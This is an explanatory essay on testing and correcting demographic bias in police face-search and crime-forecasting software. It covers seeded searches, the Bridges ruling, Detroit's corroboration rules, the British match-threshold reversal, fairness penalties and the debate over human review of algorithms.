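When the log lacks the right answers, an overseer can create test cases with known answers. In a seeded search, the overseer submits a picture of a volunteer, already knowing whether that person is in the database. The National Physical Laboratory used this method when it placed known faces among custody photographs, and a police force could do the same with its own software, threshold and database. Running the pictures in bulk tests the software, while mixing them into the normal workload also tests the reviewers, provided they do not know which cases are tests.

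The force needs enough different volunteers in each group, because repeating searches for a few people gives false confidence. It should use pictures as poor as the ones officers submit. It must stop each test before anyone acts on the result, since a wrong candidate would be a real person in the custody database.

An overseer can check a crime forecast against a victim survey, like the one behind the Bogotá simulation, by comparing each district's share of forecasts with its share of crime in the survey. This is the nearest equivalent to seeding the system with test cases, which isn't possible for crime forecasts because it would require staging crimes.

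Small samples limit surveys as well. Suppose interviewers speak to 500 people in a district and find 80 victims, 16 of whom reported the crime. The reporting rate in the sample is 20%, but the rate across the district could plausibly be from 13% to 30%. If police recorded 100 crimes there, the real number might be from about 330 to 770. A survey of this size can reveal a severe gap between districts but not a mild one. Victim surveys also cannot count offences without a victim to interview, such as drug possession.

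### Reviewing the data and using outside tests

An overseer can find some faults without any calculation. With a forecasting tool, they can check which offences and patrol discoveries are in the training data, and whether the records cover a period of unlawful policing. With a face search, they can check whose photographs are in the database, how old the photographs are and who set the threshold for a match.

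Details of a face matcher's training data are harder to obtain than test results, and less useful. In the South Wales case, a manager at the supplier, part of the Japanese company NEC, said the training set had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the details, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for the challenger, said nobody could rule out bias without them. But balanced data can still produce unequal errors, as the retraining experiments showed. The police would have learned more by testing the software's output, and the supplier would not have had to reveal its data.

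Outside testers have independence and skills that most forces lack, but their results apply only to the people and settings they tested. The Western Australia Police Force cites the National Physical Laboratory's work as evidence of "minimal demographic variation". The laboratory drew its volunteers from Britain and compared Asian, Black and White people, so its results are not direct evidence about Aboriginal Australians.

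An outside audit may also not fully assess the tool that most needs attention. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) explains that the regulator observed the two forces' mobile app but gave feedback rather than formal recommendations because the pilot was at an early stage. Officers in South Wales were using the app to scan people that year.

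### The duty to find out

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the South Wales case after being near two deployments of live face search in Cardiff. Part of his claim relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how a policy could affect different groups. A lower court dismissed the claim in 2019, largely because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased.

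In August 2020, the Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. It wrote that the lower court had "put the cart before the horse", because the purpose of the duty is to stop an authority from overlooking information it should consider. If the police do not know whether their software is biased, they must take reasonable steps to find out, both before and while they use it. The duty also applies during a trial of the software, and the force cannot pass it to someone else. The court understood why a supplier might keep its training data secret, but held that this did not excuse the police from checking.

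South Wales Police had also relied on the fact that an officer reviewed every alert before anyone acted on it. The court answered that people make mistakes too, especially when they identify strangers, and that in any case checking each alert does not show whether the software is biased.

The judges did not find that the software discriminated, and the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was "no clear evidence" of racial or sexual bias. Bridges also won on privacy and data protection grounds, partly because police had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. The court rejected his argument that the intrusion on him was disproportionate.

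Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the decision as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm. Putting that burden on the police makes sense because someone who walks past a camera has no access to the software, the alerts or the training data.

However, the duty only governs how a force reaches its decision. A force that measures a gap and considers it rigorously can still decide how much weight to give it, although other discrimination laws still apply. The court also did not specify a test or a minimum number of searches, which leaves room for weak assessments. Essex Police wrote in its equality assessment that it had "carefully considered issues regarding bias and algorithmic injustice". Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that the document,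 which campaigners obtained through a freedom of information request, was full of inconsistencies and used poor methods.

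## Correcting bias, and how well each remedy works

A police force that finds a gap in error rates may not be able to close it alone, because nobody controls the whole tool. Reviewers can reject an incorrect face match but cannot change the software. The force can change the settings, but usually only the developer can change the training data. Most remedies also have drawbacks, such as extra staff time, lost leads or less accurate forecasts.

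### Better checks by reviewers

Seeing the software's decision changes how much similarity people require before they accept a match, so one remedy is to have reviewers form their own view first. They cannot do this completely with a face search, because the software has already chosen the candidates. But the police force can shuffle the candidates, hide their scores, and ask reviewers to write down the distinguishing features of the probe image, such as the shape of an ear, before they see any other face.

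Some evidence for this comes from outside policing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose ingredients for healthier meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants copied fewer of its mistakes when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. They also liked those designs less, so a police force that adds such a step should expect some reviewers to rush it.

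A related remedy is to hide information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's criminal record, from the analyst. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 DNA analysts the data from a rape case in Georgia. The original analysts knew that one suspect had been implicated by another, and had concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor to the DNA mixture. Of the 17, who did not know this, 12 excluded him, 4 found the data inconclusive and 1 agreed with the original result. Context may not explain the whole difference, because the 17 came from another laboratory and disagreed among themselves. Still, hiding the context requires only a colleague who decides what the analyst should see.

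The force should hide the suspect's height, alibi and distance from the scene only while the reviewer compares the faces. The detective who takes over needs these details to recognise a wrong match.

A second reviewer can remove many of the remaining errors. In the earlier example, software returned a false candidate in 1% of searches for group A and 10% for group B, and reviewers wrongly accepted 20% of those for A and 30% for B. If a second reviewer makes errors at the same rates but independently, and both must agree, the share of searches ending in a false match falls from 0.2% to 0.04% for A and from 3% to 0.9% for B. However, the gap between the groups grows from 15-fold to more than 22-fold. If the second reviewer knows the first one's answer and goes along with it 80% of the time, the rate for B falls only to 2.4%. Requiring agreement also loses true matches, because two independent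 reviewers who each recognise 80% of them will both recognise only 64%.

Written reasons let a supervisor see whether a reviewer compared the faces or just accepted the top candidate. British police do not always have such records. The police inspectorate found that forces were not always logging their searches, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Some evidence suggests that accountability also makes people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000) found that, in a simulated flight task, people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of over-reliance. A force that judges its reviewers by how many leads they produce may not get this benefit.

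These extra steps may take less staff time than they seem to. According to CaraComp, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one face. If each search that returned a face got a ten-minute second check, the checks would take about 36,000 hours a year, or the time of about 22 full-time staff across the UK.

### Corroboration and Detroit's rules

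Corroboration protects people best when it does not depend on how the suspect looks. By the end of 2019, Detroit police had limited face searches to serious crimes and required a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each match. In February 2023, they still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A face search had produced her name, and the victim had then picked her photograph from a line-up, so both steps relied on her appearance.

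The June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams dealt with that weakness. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the new rules include the following:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
- Before they put a face search candidate in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
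- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department has to audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The most important rule is that detectives must find independent evidence before holding a line-up. In the earlier invented example, a suspect from a face search had a 20% chance of being guilty, which rose only to 33% when a witness picked him. If detectives first find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, such as phone records that place him nearby, the chance of guilt is 71% before the line-up and 83% after the witness picks him. However, the rule will leave some guilty people free because detectives find nothing else against them.

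Wrongful arrests are too rare to show yet whether the rules work. Detroit had three publicly known cases from 2019 to the settlement, or about one every two years. At that rate, there would be roughly a one in four chance of seeing none from the settlement to December 2026 even if the rules had not changed. The audit of old warrants is better evidence because it includes cases that never reached a lawyer or a newspaper.

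### The British threshold dispute

A police force can protect people from false matches without relying on reviewers by raising the match threshold. British police raised the threshold for the Police National Database but later reversed the decision.

According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026), the National Physical Laboratory shared draft findings of bias with the Home Office in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the findings that September. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Under the new threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative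 leads, and the council reversed its decision the month after making it.

In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change reduced bias by race, age and gender, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a previously effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

A fall from 56% to 14% sounds like a disaster for detectives, but a possible match is not the same as the right person. The figures fit two very different situations. Assume that the original threshold found 99% of the people who were in the database and that the higher one returned no wrong faces. The effect then depends on how many true matches the higher threshold kept. It might have kept 92%, as in the laboratory at a threshold of 0.9, or only 30% because police pictures are much worse:

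| Results per 100 searches | Right person, original threshold | Right person, higher threshold | Only wrong faces, original threshold | Only wrong faces, higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher threshold keeps 92% of true matches | 15 | 14 | 41 | 0 |
| Higher threshold keeps 30% of true matches | 46 | 14 | 10 | 0 |

In the first case, the higher threshold spared reviewers 41 useless results and missed one offender. In the second, it missed 32 offenders. The first case seems more likely, since only 2% of searches in Scotland in 2023–24 produced a positive match, although poor images and missed matches may have lowered that number. Police could have found out by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds. They could also have tried a threshold in between, such as 0.85, which did well in the laboratory.

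Police chiefs defended the reversal as a way to protect the public. DESIblitz quotes the police lead for the database as saying the decision "was not taken lightly" and showed the balance police have to strike. The NPCC reissued its training and guidance, and both it and the Home Office relied on human review to protect people from the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

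The police argument deserves more weight than Fussey gives it, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free to attack someone else. But the council gave up a safeguard whose effect the laboratory had measured and relied instead on one that nobody had evaluated. Two years later, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries after a match.

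Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members hold forces to account locally, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT.

Outside overseers had no chance to object. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal, but the public did not hear until December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. In its published summary of the test, the Home Office listed the reissued training and a replacement algorithm among its responses but left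 out the threshold that police had raised and then lowered. The Home Office and the NPCC have also refused to say what the threshold is now.

### Replacing the software, better pictures and suspension

Replacing the algorithm can reduce errors for every group without the same loss of leads. In the laboratory's test, Idemia's software separated true and false matches perfectly across a wide range of thresholds. The main drawbacks are expense and delay. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the new algorithm was due to enter service that year. In November 2026, the Home Office said forces could start to adopt it in 2027, about three years after the laboratory's first warning.

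New software will not prevent another dispute about the threshold. The Home Office now describes the algorithm as "without bias", but in an earlier summary it said only that the software has settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups. It also said that policing could change those settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If poor pictures reduce the scores of true matches, forces may again ask for a lower threshold, and the gaps between groups could return.

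Refusing to search with poor probe images would help with any algorithm. It might have stopped the search that led to Robert Williams. British inspectors found that users were still submitting blurred pictures. Better pictures of the people in the database also help. The Scottish review recommended that police improve the resolution of custody images before joining the new national matching service, according to Biometric Update.

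A quality rule can introduce bias. Cameras often underexpose dark skin, so a fixed brightness standard would reject more pictures of Black suspects. That would protect innocent Black people from false matches, but it would leave more crimes by Black offenders unsolved, and their victims may well be Black too. A force should therefore record rejected images by group and fix the lighting in its custody suites, which it controls, before attributing the problem to shop cameras.

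When a force does not know how large the gap between groups is, it can stop using the tool while it finds out. Essex Police paused its use of live face search after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory then ran tests, and the force used the evidence to choose a threshold at which the laboratory found no significant difference between groups.

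Suspending a system means losing its benefits, which are hard to measure. The Home Office credits fixed live cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, about one a day, and cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. The arrests are a reasonable guide to what might be lost during a pause, though police would have caught some of those people anyway. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence because other changes since the previous year could also have contributed to it.

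Pausing retrospective search would be harder than pausing live search, because every British force uses the same database and detectives rely on it in serious cases. Police could suspend it partially, however, by requiring a higher match threshold for shoplifting than for murder, where a missed match does much more harm.

### Fixing a forecast's data

Police can weaken a feedback loop by leaving incidents that officers discovered themselves out of the training data, as the Pittsburgh experiment did by forecasting only serious violent crime. This takes almost no work if the records show how police learned of each incident. The force can no longer forecast drug offences, though those forecasts were the least reliable, and the bias in victims' reports remains.

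A developer who wants to keep discovered incidents in the data can reweight them, as the urn correction does. Simulations suggest that this corrects for the effect of patrol numbers. Reweighting victims' reports worked less well in the Bogotá simulation, where the predicted hot spots were often in the wrong squares.

Random patrols would give every area a known chance of a visit, which the urn correction needs, but it would take many visits to detect differences in crime between areas. Suppose a force makes 20 patrol visits a day and sends one to a random square. If the squares are split evenly between two districts, each district would get about 180 random visits a year. If officers discover a crime on 5% of visits, they will find about nine crimes in each district, with a standard error of three. Even if one district had twice as much crime as the other, the force might not notice for several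 years.

The case for random patrols is therefore theoretical, and it is strongest for detecting extreme differences. Like the urn correction, random patrols cannot remove bias in what officers do once they arrive.

### Fairness penalties and their cost

Developers can also change what the model tries to achieve. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A Penalized Likelihood Method for Balancing Accuracy and Fairness in Predictive Policing*, took a PredPol-style model and added a penalty for unequal patrols. An ordinary model chooses the settings that make the recorded crimes most likely. Theirs instead maximised, in simplified form,

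log L − χP

where L is the likelihood of the recorded crimes, P is larger when groups' shares of patrols differ from their shares of the population, and χ sets how much fairness counts. If χ is 0, the model is the ordinary one. This is the method that PredPol did not adopt. In Indianapolis, it could bring patrols into line with the city's demographics, at some cost in accuracy.

In an invented example, a city has 20 patrols and two districts of equal population. The 20 squares with the most recorded crime are all in district A, with 0.10 recorded crimes a day in each, while the highest squares in district B have 0.06. Sending every patrol to A covers 2.0 recorded crimes a day. Splitting the patrols evenly covers 1.6, a loss of 20%, because half of them move to squares with less recorded crime.

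But that loss is measured in recorded crime. If police hear about every crime in A and only half of those in B, each of B's squares actually has 0.12 crimes a day, and the even split covers 2.2 actual crimes instead of 2.0. In that case the penalty improves the forecast, although a test against police records would show the opposite. If the records are accurate, equal patrols take protection away from the people most likely to be victims, as PredPol's chief executive objected. A force needs a victim survey or some other outside measure to tell whether its records are accurate.

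Matching patrols to population is also only one idea of fairness. It makes sense if patrols mainly burden residents with stops and arrests, but less sense if they are mainly a service. A buyer should ask the developer for results at several values of χ and let people who answer to the public choose the value.

### Separate thresholds for each group

In academic experiments, retraining face search models on an equal mix of demographic groups roughly halved the accuracy gap between them. Giving each group its own match threshold is a faster remedy. With Cognitec's software, a single threshold of 0.8 gave false positive rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for White people. Thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for White people would have brought the rates to 1.2% and 2.4%.

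The law is likely to be an obstacle to setting different score thresholds by race. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, and a public body cannot justify it with a good aim. A White man who came under suspicion with a score of 0.76 would have a strong complaint if a Black man with the same score would not. In the United States, courts apply their strictest test to racial classifications by government. The police would also have to sort every face by race, which would cause problems for people of mixed ancestry.

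One could try to adjust scores without using demographic information, by comparing each face with a sample of others and lowering its scores if it resembles many of them. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reported that standard methods of this kind do not improve fairness at strict thresholds. Adding demographic information gave better results, but it brings back the legal problem. Raising a single threshold for everyone is less efficient but much easier to defend.

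### What the law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers several of these remedies. It requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and requires developers to check for bias, especially where a system's output affects its future input. High-risk systems include remote facial identification and tools that assess a person's risk of offending using more than profiling alone. But the Act's list of high-risk police uses does not include maps that predict where crime will happen, so its rule on feedback loops may not apply to these tools, where it is most needed.

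The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and overseers remain aware of automation bias. For remote identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule would be valuable for police, but the Act exempts law enforcement where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A separate clause forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a retrospective match.

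Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A score like Chicago's would probably break this rule if police used it by itself. Because of the word "solely", a force could avoid the ban by adding an officer's assessment, however little thought the officer gives it.

Most of the other duties have been delayed. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing. The Act does not bind British police.

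On 4 November 2026, the British government proposed its own law, under which police technologies would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A legal code of practice would set standards for all forces. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

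A duty to test would not have prevented the threshold reversal, because police already had the test results when they made it. The new code would need to specify who may change a threshold after a test, what evidence they need and whom they must tell. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law and which it would leave to the code. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The new rules are to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government has yet to put before Parliament.

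American states have concentrated on corroboration, with rules that differ in important details:

- Washington, under a law passed in 2020, forbids police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. Vendors must also let outsiders test their software for unequal performance.
- Maryland, since October 2024, has required additional, independently obtained evidence, and restricts searches to listed crimes. The word "independently" gives a defendant grounds to argue that a line-up built around the match does not count.
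- Virginia, since 2022, has barred police from using a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant. It also requires software to find at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between groups.

Virginia's affidavit rule could backfire because a magistrate who hears only about the witness may not realise that the witness picked a look-alike chosen by software. The state's accuracy standard also measures how often software finds true matches, although the danger to an innocent person is a false match. Cognitec's software found 99% of true matches at the same setting that produced many false ones for Black women. Maryland's approach to corroboration is better, but no state rule can help much if the police file never mentions the search.

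### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who also worked on the experiments with risk scores, argues that a legal duty of human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. He also argues that once a policy promises that a person will check each result, an agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise be unacceptable. If the tool then causes harm, the blame can fall on the officer who missed the error instead of on the people who built or bought the tool.

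The British threshold dispute fits this argument closely. Police and ministers knew the software was biased and cited human review as the reason they could keep using it.

Durham police offer a less certain example. In 2017, they introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high and helped determine who could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing charges. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reports that officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. This does not prove that they relied on it too much, because they might have reached the same decisions without it. To find out, someone would need to record officers' judgements before they saw the rating.

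People do sometimes catch a tool's errors, which limits Green's claim about what they can do. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania rejected many faulty scores because they had information that the software lacked. In face search, this limits his claim only slightly, because the first reviewer often has only two pictures.

The EDPS accepts much of Green's diagnosis but still wants to keep human oversight. It recommends that organisations show how confident the system is, give operators real authority to overrule it, and design screens that encourage critical thinking. If operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, it says, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. For police, that would mean the software has to be acceptable before anyone relies on a reviewer to correct it.

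Green does not propose removing the reviewers either. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit this evidence for public review and approval. This could delay a tool that would help victims, but for face search the main test need not take long. Before British police lowered the threshold in 2024, they could have mixed known false candidates into reviewers' ordinary work and counted how many the reviewers caught for each group.
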